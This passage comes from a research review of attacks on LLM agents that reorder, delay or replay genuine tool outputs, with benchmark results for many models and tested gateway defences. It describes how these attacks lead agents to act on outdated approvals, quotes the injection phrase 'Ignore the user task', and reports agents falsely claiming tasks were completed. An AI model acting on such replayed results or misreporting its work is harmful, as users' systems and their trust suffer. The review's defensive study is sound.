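The order could affect the decision in two ways. The model might stick to a provisional choice it made after the first output, or it might respond to the order of the text itself. To separate them, Vashagh also gave the models all three outputs in a single prompt, with no provisional choices, and changed only the order of the text. Each order had 10 runs:

| Model | Cloud, natural | Cloud, attacked | Shipping, natural | Shipping, attacked |
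|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | 60% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Changing only the order of the text in the prompt moved Claude from never choosing A in the cloud scenario to always choosing it.

The history a model accumulates by reading outputs one at a time also affects its choice. Under the natural order in the cloud scenario, Claude chose A in 14 of 30 runs when it read the outputs one at a time, but in none of 10 when it read them together. Gemini's large shift in the cloud scenario disappeared in the single prompt, while DeepSeek, which had barely shifted when reading step by step, went from 0% to 50%. Results from one way of delivering outputs are therefore a poor guide to how the same model will behave with the other.

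### One and two inversions

Vashagh also varied the size of the reordering. An inversion is a pair of outputs that arrive in the opposite of their natural order. The cloud attack above has two inversions, because the reliability output falls behind both others, and the shipping attack has one. In a further experiment, each model read the outputs one at a time, 15 times for each number of inversions. The figures give the number of runs, out of 15, in which it chose A:

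| Model | Cloud, no inversion | Cloud, one | Cloud, two | Shipping, no inversion | Shipping, one | Shipping, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 14 | 14 | 1 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 15 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A single inversion, with no output delayed by more than 66 milliseconds, took GPT-5.6 Sol from 0 runs to 14 in the cloud scenario. A second inversion added nothing in the cloud scenario and weakened the attack in shipping. For Gemini in shipping, almost all of the effect came with the second inversion. Three outputs can be arranged in two orders that have one inversion and two that have two. Vashagh doesn't say which orders were used, so the results may depend more on which output came first or last than on the number of inversions.

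The length of a delay is therefore a poor measure of the harm it can do. A rule that rejected outputs more than 100 milliseconds late would have stopped the 136-millisecond cloud attack but not the one-inversion variant, which worked about as well.

### Limits of the experiment

Vashagh found the attacked orders on GPT-5.6 Sol and used them unchanged on the other models. The results for those other models therefore measure how well an attack transfers, and an attacker who searched for orders on each model separately might do better. In shipping, for example, the transferred order lowered Gemini only from 100% to 80%, but two inversions lowered it to 1 run in 15. The orders were selected for their effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the paper doesn't report how many orders or scenarios the search covered, so that model's 83.3% may be well above what an attacker could expect on a typical task.

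The options also seem to be close to a tie. In a control that gave the models all outputs at once in a fixed order, Gemini chose A in every run of both scenarios, while Claude never chose it and GPT-5.6 Sol chose it in 2 of 20 runs. If capable models disagree this much over the same evidence, a small influence can change the choice. The scenarios have no correct answer, so the experiment shows that decisions changed but not that they got worse. Order might matter much less where one option is clearly better.

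The baselines also vary. Claude chose A under the natural cloud order in 14 of 30 runs (46.7%) in the main experiment but in 4 of 15 (26.7%) in the inversion experiment. If the true rate was the same in both, an exact test gives about a one in three chance of a gap at least this large, so samples of this size can easily differ by 20 points by chance. Claude's rise to 93.3% is larger than that, but all of DeepSeek's changes in the main experiment are smaller.

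Vashagh simulated the arrival times rather than attacking a production system. Delays on real networks often vary by tens of milliseconds, so some of these reorderings could happen without an attacker. An agent that appends outputs as they arrive might then make different decisions on different days from the same evidence.

### Order effects in larger studies

Researchers found order effects in language models before anyone used them in a timing attack. Vashagh cites Schilcher and colleagues (2025), who measured these effects across several model families and found that they vary with the model and the task.

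One likely cause is causal attention, the rule in most language models that each piece of text can draw only on the text before it. In Vashagh's cloud scenario, a model that reads reliability first processes it before reading the cost, and a later output can't change that processing. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested this explanation on multiple-choice reading questions with 21 open models of up to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was 14.7 points lower when the passage came after the question and options than when it came first. The gap was close to zero in models where text can also draw on what comes after it. Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 points. The experiment moved a passage relative to a question, not tool outputs, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't prove that the mechanism explains ChronosAttack.

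Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, tested seven judges, language models that read a proposed tool call with the policy and the conversation, and then allow it, block it or refer it to the user. They presented 98 proposed actions, which they hadn't selected by outcome, with the same evidence in up to 11 orders. Six judges changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the actions, and the seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 7%. When the order stayed the same, each judge's decisions differed between repeated runs on at most about 4% of the actions.

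These changes would matter to an attacker because, for the six less stable judges, 71% to 86% of the actions that a judge didn't allow under the standard order were allowed under at least one other order. The judges read all the evidence in one prompt, so the result is closest to Vashagh's single-prompt condition. With this result, order effects are unlikely to be limited to two hand-picked scenarios, although these actions also lack reference answers.

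In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) used questions with known answers to test how the order of options affects ten decision models, which choose quickly from a list. On a set of difficult knowledge questions, the share that a model answered correctly under every tested order was 13.5% to 64.2% lower than its average accuracy. Order can therefore cause clear errors as well as tip close choices. The effect also built up over successive steps. By the fifth step of a set of web tasks, eight of the ten models retained less than half of their average accuracy under the worst order.

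All these tests changed an order that had no meaning. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, studied conflicting reports that state when events happened, and varied the event times separately from the order of the text. They measured how many percentage points each change moved the share of runs in which a model chose one particular answer:

| Model | Effect of text order | Effect of event time |
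|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −43.7 | 52.3 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | +39.4 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −13.8 | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −2.3 | 25.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −0.2 | 99.8 |

Opposite signs mean that reordering moved the models in opposite directions, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini in ChronosAttack. GPT-6 Sol followed the event times almost perfectly, so text order could have almost no effect. Claude Opus 4.7 barely responded to text order on average, but it relied much less on event times than GPT-6 Sol did.

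For the budget-file example, this suggests that a signed timestamp in the text of each output would help an agent running on GPT-6 Sol recognize that the revocation came after the approval, whatever order they arrived in. An agent running on Qwen3.5-27B could still go by the order of arrival. Timestamps wouldn't settle a choice like the one in ChronosAttack, where the time of a cost report doesn't affect which provider is better.

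### Waiting for all outputs and voting over orders

Vashagh tested two defences. The first is a barrier, which holds the outputs for a decision until all of them have arrived and then presents them together in the natural order. The second is a vote, which asks the model for a decision under each of the six possible orders. It returns an option that wins at least four votes and otherwise abstains. The barrier had 15 runs per model and scenario, and the vote had 10. The figures give the share of runs that ended with A:

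| Model | Barrier, cloud | Barrier, shipping | Vote, cloud | Vote, shipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.0% | 26.7% | 0% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the barrier in place, a delay only changes when the model reads the outputs, so the attacker can no longer control their order. Gemini also chose A in every control run, so its 100% rate doesn't count as a successful attack.

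Fixing the order leaves the model as sensitive to order as before and gives control to whoever picks the order. The single-prompt results suggest that Claude would have chosen A every time if a developer had happened to fix the order as risk, cost, reliability.

Sorting by name can also affect how often attacks succeed. In one security benchmark, Bounite and Iklassov compared a tool list in alphabetical order with the same list reversed. Attacks on the model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 193 of 400 cases with the alphabetical list and 118 with the reversed one. The benchmark's malicious tools all had names that began with a capital letter, which sort ahead of lower-case names. A barrier that sorted outputs by tool name could give the same advantage to an attacker who names a tool. Bounite and Iklassov instead shuffle the items with a secret key, so outsiders can't predict their positions.

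The barrier is also vulnerable to an attacker who withholds outputs. If one of three outputs never arrives, the agent waits forever. A time limit ends the wait, but the agent must then either decide on two outputs, which lets the attacker choose what evidence it lacks, or refuse to decide, which lets the attacker block any decision. Vashagh's attacker can't remove outputs, so the experiment didn't test this. The barrier also requires an advance list of the outputs to wait for, which wouldn't include an unrequested revocation.

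The vote covers every order, so the order of arrival does not affect it. It can also reveal that a decision depends on order. For Claude in the cloud scenario, the six orders split three to three between A and B in all ten runs, and the vote abstained each time. The barrier did not reveal this dependence. For Gemini in the shipping scenario, the barrier led to A in all 15 runs, while the vote led to another option in eight runs and an abstention in two.

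Withholding an output also stalls the vote, which has to wait for every output. The vote needs n! model calls for n outputs, one for each possible order. Three outputs take 6 calls, five take 120, and ten take 3,628,800.

Using only a few orders takes less computation. Bounite and Iklassov asked their judges about each action under three secretly keyed orders and accepted a decision only if all three answers agreed, though an agreed answer may still be wrong. Two independent evaluations of the same action contradicted each other in 3% to 47% of cases with a single order, depending on the judge, and in 0% to 2% with three. Requiring agreement led to abstention on 5% to 11% of actions for the three most stable judges and 38% to 65% for the other four.

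Changing the model can avoid the extra calls. Liu and colleagues tested tree attention, which processes the options as parallel branches. Each branch can draw on the shared question but not on the other options, and all branches start from the same position, so their order can't affect the result. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points when the researchers added tree attention to an already trained model and stayed the same when they trained the model with it. They used lists of options and models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and nobody has reported a test on tool outputs. Tree attention also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

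Changing the prompt is easier but less reliable. Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts, including event times, at the end of the prompt. This cut the effect of text order from 41.8 to 6.6 points in Qwen3.5-27B but increased it by 9.7 points in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

### Late results without an attacker

In ChronosAttack, every output arrives before the final decision, but a longer delay would leave the agent to work without a result it needs. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in that situation, without an attacker. It combined 358 checked tasks into 712 sets of two or three. After each call, the simulated tool returns a notice that the result isn't ready, and the agent can work on another task until the result arrives. A set counts as solved only if, for every task, the agent makes the right calls and leaves the simulated system in the right state.

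GPT-4.1 had the best score, 38.1%, and GPT-5 reached 31.3%. Newer models may do better. Low scores alone don't show that delay is the problem, because handling several tasks at once is difficult even with immediate results. For four open models, Shi and colleagues also report scores without delay. Weighted over all 712 sets, they compare as follows:

| Model | Immediate results | Delayed results |
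|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 6.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 15.9% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.9% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.7% | 31.0% |

Delay cut the three lower scores by more than half and Qwen2.5-72B's by about a fifth. With a longer delay, in which every result took two turns to arrive, GPT-4.1's score fell to 26.4%, but Qwen-Max's rose from 25.6% to 30.8%.

The weaker models often made the next call in a task before the result it depended on had arrived, and some invented the missing values. An attacker who delays a result could provoke the same error, perhaps more easily, because the agent would get no message telling it to wait. Many agent programs avoid the problem by pausing the model until the result of a call returns. In programs that let the model continue, a gateway could block any call whose inputs haven't arrived, provided it has a record of which calls depend on which results.

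## Experiments that replay genuine tool outputs

In ChronosAttack, each output reached the agent only once, in the task for which it was requested. Zhi and colleagues instead tested replay with ReplayBench, a benchmark that delivers genuine outputs in tasks or states for which they are not valid and measures how often the agent then makes a wrong, lasting change to an outside system.

Earlier benchmarks included attacks with a similar name. *MCIP* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "replay injection" for repeated calls to the same function, so the attack repeats the agent's call and not the tool's output. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as replaying previous interactions, which is closer to the meaning here. But it is only one of 20 attack types across 245 test cases. About 30 of those cases target the host, and these are split among replay and three other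 attack types.

### How ReplayBench builds a test case

Suppose an agent looks up order 1837 in one task and gets a correct status. In a separate task, it has to cancel order 2941. If it receives the status of order 1837 instead of a result about order 2941, it may cancel order 1837. In this error, called misbinding, the agent uses an unaltered result in a task where it isn't valid.

Each ReplayBench case combines a scenario, a type of failure and a route by which the old result returns. The 19 scenarios include email, calendars, payments, prescriptions, software releases and smart-home devices. Each has simulated tools and a stored state that a program can check afterwards. The four types of failure are easiest to see in the file-sharing scenario, where a tool approves the sharing of a file called `report-north`:

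- *Cross-task replay*: the approval arrives in a task about another file, `report-south`.
- *Stale-context replay*: the owner revokes the approval, and the old approval then arrives again.
- *Duplicate-effect replay*: the agent has already shared the file, and the same approval leads it to share the file again.
- *Out-of-order replay*: the approval arrives again after a cancellation, at a point in the workflow where it no longer applies.

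Cross-task replay is the only type in which the replayed result has the wrong file name, so comparing file names can't reveal the other three.

The old result can return by three routes. In durable recovery, the test software saves it in a database, and a recovery program later passes it to the new task. In queue redelivery, it stays in an outbox until a worker removes it. In cache resume, the agent reloads it as part of a saved session. Zhi and colleagues present these routes as controlled versions of common designs, but they cite real faults in LangGraph and MCP software as a reason to study them.

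A trial begins with a source task, which runs normally and gets a real result from its own tool call. The test software stores that result. A target task then starts, and when it is due a tool result, the software delivers the stored one. The agent then decides for itself what to do. All its actions take place in a local sandbox, and at the end a separate program reloads the saved state and checks it for a forbidden change.

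Zhi and colleagues measure four stages, each as a share of valid trials:

1. *Delivery*: the old result becomes visible to the agent in the target task.
2. *Wrong action*: the agent generates an action that violates the correctness rule for the case.
3. *Acceptance*: the action passes the checks in the software that carries it out.
4. *Final-state error*: the checking program finds a wrong, lasting change.

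Trials that a model's provider blocked, or that returned nothing, don't count as valid, because otherwise a crash would look like resistance to the attack. In the cross-task trials, almost every old result reached the agent, and the rates at the three later stages were nearly equal in the vulnerable configurations. So the outcome depended on whether the model generated the wrong action. The software accepted nearly all such actions because, with no defence switched on, it didn't check which task a result belonged to.

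### One email case

In one case the paper describes in detail, the agent's source task is to verify `attachment_A.docx` without sending it. The tool returns an approval that includes the file's name and the identifier `attachment-A`. The test software uses a hash to confirm that the stored approval is unchanged, then delivers it in a task about `attachment_B.docx`. In that task, DeepSeek V4 Pro called the verifier for attachment B, received the approval for attachment A, and sent attachment A. The checking program recorded a final-state error.

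The user's message in the target task makes this harder to interpret. The user told the agent to verify attachment B first, but added that if the verification was still in progress and the visible session already contained an approved object, "you may act now using that object_id". Attachment A was such an object, so an agent that sent it was arguably following instructions. On a stricter reading, the user had asked only about attachment B, and the permission covered only approvals from the current task.

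The paper doesn't report how many other cases contain this permission. It states that the agent is never directly instructed to perform the wrong action, but here that is true only in the sense that the message doesn't name attachment A. The email case comes from a comparison with prompt injection. The comparison reused runs from the main experiment where the set-up was identical, and all its replay rates match those in the main experiment, so the main email runs probably used the same message. If the other scenarios have similar wording, the models' results may differ partly because some models take a permission more literally than others.

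### Cross-task replay on eight models

The main experiment covered cross-task replay with eight models, seven scenarios and three frameworks, which are software libraries that run the tool-call loop. That makes 168 combinations, normally with ten trials each. The mean final-state error rate was 0.649, and in 64 combinations every valid trial ended in an error. From lowest to highest, the rates for each model, averaged over scenarios and frameworks, were as follows:

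| Model | Mean final-state error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.019 | 0.000–0.048 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.219 | 0.124–0.324 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.610 | 0.486–0.733 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.719 | 0.643–0.786 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.843 | 0.738–0.924 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.876 | 0.790–0.948 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.943 | 0.838–1.000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.967 | 0.933–0.995 |

The choice of model accounts for about 74% of the variation between the 168 combinations. To get this figure, one compares how far the model means lie from the overall mean with how far the individual combinations do. Each model appears in 21 combinations, so

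share = 21 × Σ(model mean − 0.649)² ÷ Σ(combination − 0.649)² ≈ 18.2 ÷ 24.5 ≈ 0.74

Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Opus 5 contribute two thirds of the numerator, so the 74% mostly reflects the gap between these two models and the other six. It doesn't explain why those two resisted. Scenarios account for another 6% and frameworks for less than 1%.

Frameworks can still matter a great deal in one setting. In the email scenario, Gemini 3.8 Flash had an error rate of 0 with LlamaIndex, 0.80 with LangGraph and 1.00 with the OpenAI Agents SDK. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates with the same frameworks were 0.10, 0.80 and 1.00. A developer who tested either model with LlamaIndex and then switched frameworks could lose almost all the resistance they had measured.

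Ten trials give only a rough estimate of any single error rate. Zero errors in ten trials, for example, is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%. Zhi and colleagues extended four combinations to 30 trials. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.80 to 0.93 in email and from 0.70 to 0.87 in file sharing, and stayed at 1.00 in calendars. Qwen3.8-Max, which had made no errors in file sharing, made two in 30 trials. The high and low rates remained far apart, so the broad ranking is more reliable than the individual figures.

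### Revoked approvals, duplicates and wrong order

The other three types of failure were harder for models to resist. In the file-sharing scenario, Zhi and colleagues tested each type on the same eight models and three frameworks, for a total of 24 combinations. The error rate reached 1.00 in 22 combinations for stale-context replay and in 21 each for duplicate-effect and out-of-order replay. Qwen3.8-Max failed every trial of these three types, although it had rejected every cross-task replay in the same scenario in the main experiment.

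Claude Opus 5 must also have failed every valid stale-context trial with at least one of its three frameworks, because only two combinations stayed below 1.00. The same holds for out-of-order replay, where three combinations stayed below 1.00 but one belonged to GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving at most two for Claude. Claude's mean of 0.019 therefore reflects its resistance to results about the wrong object, not to replay in general.

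These failures may depend less on the model's judgement than the cross-task failures do. The approval is genuine and concerns the right file, so if nothing in the transcript shows that the owner has revoked it, a model that trusts its tools has no reason to refuse. In that case, even a more capable model would do no better unless it asked again. The paper includes no full transcript of such a case, so it is unclear what signs of the revocation the models had.

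The paper also reports a mean error rate of 0.989 "across the full benchmark". That figure covers all 19 scenarios, all four types of failure and all three routes, but only one model with one framework: GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex. Its mean for cross-task replay was 0.954 over 57 combinations, and its rate for the other three types was 1.00 in all 171. The overall mean is

(57 × 0.954 + 171 × 1.00) ÷ 228 ≈ 0.989

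Three quarters of the combinations are of types that almost every model failed, and GPT-5.5 was already among the more vulnerable models, so the 0.989 figure is not an estimate for agents in general.

The route by which a result was stored and delivered made little difference. For GPT-5.5, error rates in email and file sharing were between 0.70 and 1.00 on every route. This is expected because all three routes deliver the same text to the model at the same point. The comparison doesn't measure how often real queues or recovery programs put results in the wrong task.

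### Duplicates without an attacker

An agent can repeat an action even when no old output reaches it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied this with nine models over 25,930 episodes in LIMBO, a set of six simulated services in which a request may time out, fail or run twice. In one common fault, the service carries out a request but its confirmation is lost. Frontier models told to do everything exactly once duplicated the action in only 0.5% of these episodes, because they checked the service's records before retrying.

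Checking whether the original request had gone through didn't help when it was still on its way. Suppose an agent asks a billing service to charge a customer, and the call times out. The agent checks the list of charges, finds nothing and sends the request again. The first request then arrives late, and the customer pays twice. The same frontier models caused duplicates in 56% of such episodes.

Li proves that no amount of checking can rule this out. Take any agent that always finishes the task within time T when the first request is lost. Now suppose the first request is only delayed, and arrives after T plus the time new entries take to appear in the records. Until the agent sends a second request, it has exactly the same information as if the first had been lost, so it sends the second request in both cases. The agent can avoid the duplicate only if it knows the longest time a request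 can take, or if the service can recognise the second request as a repeat.

A service can recognise repeats with an idempotency key, a value that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out the request for each key at most once and returns the original outcome for any repeat. When Li made every service accept keys, agents attached them in 98% of episodes, and the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key at first or changed it when they retried.

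Li's 0.5% rate is far below ReplayBench's rates for duplicate-effect replay, but the two tests gave the models different evidence. Li's agents could often look up what had already happened, and their instructions warned them against repeats. A replayed approval, by contrast, can look like a new reason to act. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, Li's agents reported the task as completed, which is a more worrying result for a company that relies on its agent to report such errors.

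### Age labels, revocation notices and similar tasks

Zhi and colleagues then tested whether extra information helps a model reject an old result. These experiments used GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex, cross-task replay and the durable recovery route. In the file-sharing scenario, they added the approval's age, an epoch label and a state version number to the approval, and either showed these fields to the model or removed them.

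For fresh results and results of intermediate age, the error rate was 1.00 whether or not the fields were visible. For very stale results, it was 1.00 with the fields hidden and 0.60 with them visible, meaning the model still acted on the result in six trials out of ten. The age field in these results contained the label `high_stale`, so the model didn't have to compare a timestamp with the current time.

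The drop to 0.60 is also uncertain. If the label had no effect, a split at least as uneven as ten errors against six would occur about 9% of the time. GPT-5.5's rate for fresh results in the standard version of this scenario varied from 0.70 in the main experiment to 0.80 and 1.00 in later ones. The approval was also for the wrong file, so the experiment tests whether a warning about age makes the model disregard a result it should have disregarded at any age.

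An explicit notice in the model's input that the earlier authorisation had been revoked worked better, reducing the error rate from 1.00 to 0.20. With the benchmark's usual ten trials, chance would produce a gap that large less than 0.1% of the time. In one run the model wrote that "authorization is currently revoked" and took no action. In another, with the same kind of notice, it shared the file without mentioning the revocation.

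The experiment had a third condition, an "implicit" change, in which the error rate stayed at 1.00. The paper describes this condition in two incompatible ways, and the error rate doesn't show which is right. In the definition, the state of the file changes and nobody tells the model, so the model could not have known and the result is no evidence about its judgement. In the example, the model's input does show that the state has changed. If the example is right, a general notice of change had no effect, which would be an important finding for anyone who designs such notices.

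Similarity between the source and target tasks affected GPT-5.5's error rate in email but not in file sharing. In email, the model acted on a replayed result in 80% to 100% of trials when the source task was similar or moderately similar, and in none when it was a calendar check. In file sharing, its error rate was 100% even when the old result came from a check on a payee. It made no clear difference in either scenario whether the two objects had nearly identical or quite different names, so an attacker doesn't need to wait for two files with easily confused names.

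### Models that refuse injected instructions

Developers often test agents against prompt injection, so it matters whether success there carries over to replay. For the comparison, Zhi and colleagues took the replayed result and added a field that told the agent to ignore the user's task and act on the old object at once. The task, tools and checking program stayed the same. The final-state error rates with LlamaIndex were:

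| Model | Replay, email | Replay, files | Injection, email | Injection, files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

A seventh model, GPT-5.6 Luna, has no figures for injection because no valid trial finished.

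DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 resisted every injection but often acted on the same result when it contained no injected instruction. Both versions contained the genuine approval for the wrong object, so DeepSeek was safer with the injection than without it. In the email case, it rejected the instruction, called the verifier for attachment B again and sent nothing. The suspicious text seems to have served as a warning about the whole result.

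The injected instruction was also crude. It began "Ignore the user task", which is close to the standard examples of prompt injection. A subtler one might have succeeded more often, so the comparison doesn't show that replay is the stronger attack. In file sharing, Qwen3.8-Max even did worse under injection than under replay, though by only 2 trials in 10. The figures do show that a model can pass an injection test and still fail a replay test of the same task.

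### Call-ID binding, one-shot tickets and state epochs

Zhi and colleagues also tested three defences in a gateway. The model and its prompt stayed the same.

Call-ID binding acts before the model reads the result:

1. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway records an identifier for that call and marks it as pending.
2. Each result carries the identifier of the call that produced it.
3. The gateway shows the result to the model only if its identifier matches the pending call.

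One-shot tickets act later, when the agent tries to change something:

1. Each result comes with a ticket that is good for one use in one session.
2. The model reads the result and chooses an action.
3. The action must include a ticket. The gateway refuses it if the ticket comes from another session or if an earlier action has already used it.

State epochs also let the model read the result, but they compare it with the present state of the object:

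1. Each object has a counter, which rises when someone revokes an approval, completes an action or cancels one.
2. Each result records the counter's value at the time.
3. Before an action, the gateway compares that value with the current one and refuses the action if they differ.

With each defence, the final-state error rate was zero in every setting tested. Those settings were cross-task replay in email and all four types of failure in file sharing, with GPT-5.5 and LlamaIndex. The measured stages show where each defence intervened. The last three columns give the share of trials in which the model still attempted the wrong action:

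| Setting | Error rate, no defence | Attempts, call-ID binding | Attempts, tickets | Attempts, epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, cross-task | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Files, cross-task | 0.70 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Files, stale context | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Files, duplicate effect | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Files, out of order | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With tickets and epochs, the model was as wrong as before, and only the gateway prevented the damage. An agent with such a gateway might still give its user a false conclusion, or use it in a later step that needs no ticket because it changes nothing. Call-ID binding avoids this by keeping the old result out of the transcript.

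A simpler check compares only the names of objects. The gateway delivers a result only if its object is the one the task concerns, and it applies the same test to the action. This stopped cross-task replay in file sharing because `report-north` and `report-south` are different names. It failed on duplicates, with an error rate of 1.00, because the old approval and the new task both concerned `report-north` and the gateway kept no record that the agent had already shared it.

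Matching names also failed against stale-context and out-of-order replay, where the gateway accepted the forbidden action in all ten trials. Zhi and colleagues note that the recorded final-state error rate for those two is still zero because the test reset the state before the final check. A reader who looked only at the final rates would wrongly conclude that matching names had worked against both.

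### What the defence tests leave open

The zeros for the gateway checks look more precise than the rates for models because each check is ordinary software with a fixed rule, not because of sample size. A check should refuse the same replay every time, so further trials of that replay would add little. It matters more whether an attacker can find a replay that the rule doesn't cover, and nobody in these tests tried to find one.

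The descriptions suggest two attacks that these checks would miss. An attacker could delay the first reply to a pending call, and call-ID binding would accept it however old it was, because the identifier would still match. In the stale-context test, the ticket check worked because an earlier action had already used the ticket. If the owner revoked an approval before the agent used it, the ticket would still be valid and the gateway would accept it. State epochs would catch both cases if the revocation reached the gateway, but an attacker could defeat them by withholding that update or answering the gateway's query with an old counter value.

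It is also unclear why state epochs stopped cross-task replay. The approval for `report-north` was genuine and, in this test, fresh. If the file's state had not changed, its counter should still have matched, and the gateway should have let the agent share it. The epoch label in the email example, `epoch-F01-01-A`, ends in the letter of the source task. If the file-sharing labels had the same form, the check may have compared tasks as well as states. In that case, a developer who used a plain counter for each object might not get the same protection.

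Zhi and colleagues followed each replay with a recovery phase to test whether the defences also block legitimate actions. They turned the replay off, restored a state in which one legitimate action was possible, and let the agent verify the object again and act. No defence refused the action, and the reported recovery rate was 1.0. But the rate excludes trials in which the recovery phase didn't finish, so a defence that made the agent give up might not have lowered it.

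In a busy system, two people may edit a file's permissions while an agent works, and a harmless change could raise the counter and cause a refusal. An agent may also retry an action because it never received the confirmation. With one-shot tickets, the retry fails, and the agent still doesn't know whether its first attempt succeeded. With an idempotency key, the service instead returns the original outcome. A key also works when the network duplicates a request after it has left the gateway. In Li's study, this fault produced duplicates in 74% of frontier models' episodes. A key does not help against a replayed approval if the agent treats the second action as new and gives it a new key.

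### Replays that a context-bound signature would stop

ReplayBench didn't use signatures, but a payload-only signature would have verified in every trial because the replayed results were unchanged. The trials with call-ID binding are the closest evidence about context-bound signatures, since both methods tie a result to the call that produced it. Call-ID binding blocked the old result in all four failure types. A signature that covers a fresh nonce from each request should do the same, if the gateway checks the nonce against the open request.

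Without a nonce, the signature would stop only some of these replays. In the email case, the request to verify attachment A differs from the request to verify attachment B, so a fingerprint of the request is enough to detect the old approval. A fingerprint can't detect a replay when the agent repeats an identical request, as it may when asking about `report-north` in a duplicate-effect case.

The advantage of a signature over call-ID binding is that an attacker on the route can't change a signed identifier to match the pending call. ReplayBench's attacker never tried to change identifiers, so the tests don't measure how much this advantage matters in practice.

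If the recovery software restores the agent's list of open requests from a saved session along with an old result, the nonce in the result matches the restored list, and the signature passes. To prevent this, the gateway has to keep its record of used nonces outside the saved session, where restoring a checkpoint can't erase it.

The owner can revoke an approval between the time it is checked and the time it is used, even if the agent received it in the normal way. No signature on the approval covers this check-to-use gap, and of the checks tested here, only a state epoch does.

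## Experiments on outdated results: changed pages, long gaps and restored checkpoints

A tool output can be true, arrive promptly and answer the right request, but still be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. Nonces and timestamps limit how old an output can be when it arrives, but it keeps getting older in the agent's transcript, even if no attacker controls the route.

Outputs become outdated in two ways. The world may change after the agent reads an output, as when an owner revokes an approval during the check-to-use gap. Or the agent may return to an earlier state while the world doesn't. After a crash, for example, recovery software may restore a checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent's memory) from before a payment. The bank has already made the payment, but the agent's transcript shows it as still to do.

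There is little research on check-to-use gaps in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorts 39 papers on the security of the software that carries out agents' actions, and places only two in the category for these gaps.

### Changes between two tool calls

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built TOCTOU-Bench from AgentDojo, a set of 97 agent tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office environments. They excluded prompt-injection tasks and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, leaving 66. Labelling these by hand, they found 56 in which one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call depends on it being unchanged. In those tasks, a change between the two calls could cause an error, but the paper reports no live attack that caused one.

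They tried three defences on an agent running GPT-4o:

- *Prompt rewriting* rephrases the user's request so that the agent checks again just before it acts, or checks and acts in one step. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the original requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice of plan.
- *State integrity monitoring* uses a list of risky pairs of tools, which GPT-4o draws up in advance from the tools' descriptions. The monitor stops the agent when its calls match a pair on the list. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions but only 14% in the agent's own plans.
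- *Tool fusing* combines the two tools of a risky pair into one, so the model doesn't have to run between the calls. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of calls the agent actually made) with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight to about five of the 66 tasks.

The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the tasks, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 12% may count only the trajectories that the monitor flagged. The monitor's published scores imply almost no false alarms, so it would have flagged about 14% of the 55, or eight tasks, which is 12% of all 66. If so, the fall to 8% means that the monitor flagged three fewer tasks, and neither figure includes most of the vulnerable ones.

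The shorter gap is a clearer result, but fusing suits only some tasks. If the agent must judge the first result before making the second call, the fused tool needs a program that can make the same judgement.

### Pages that change while a browser agent plans

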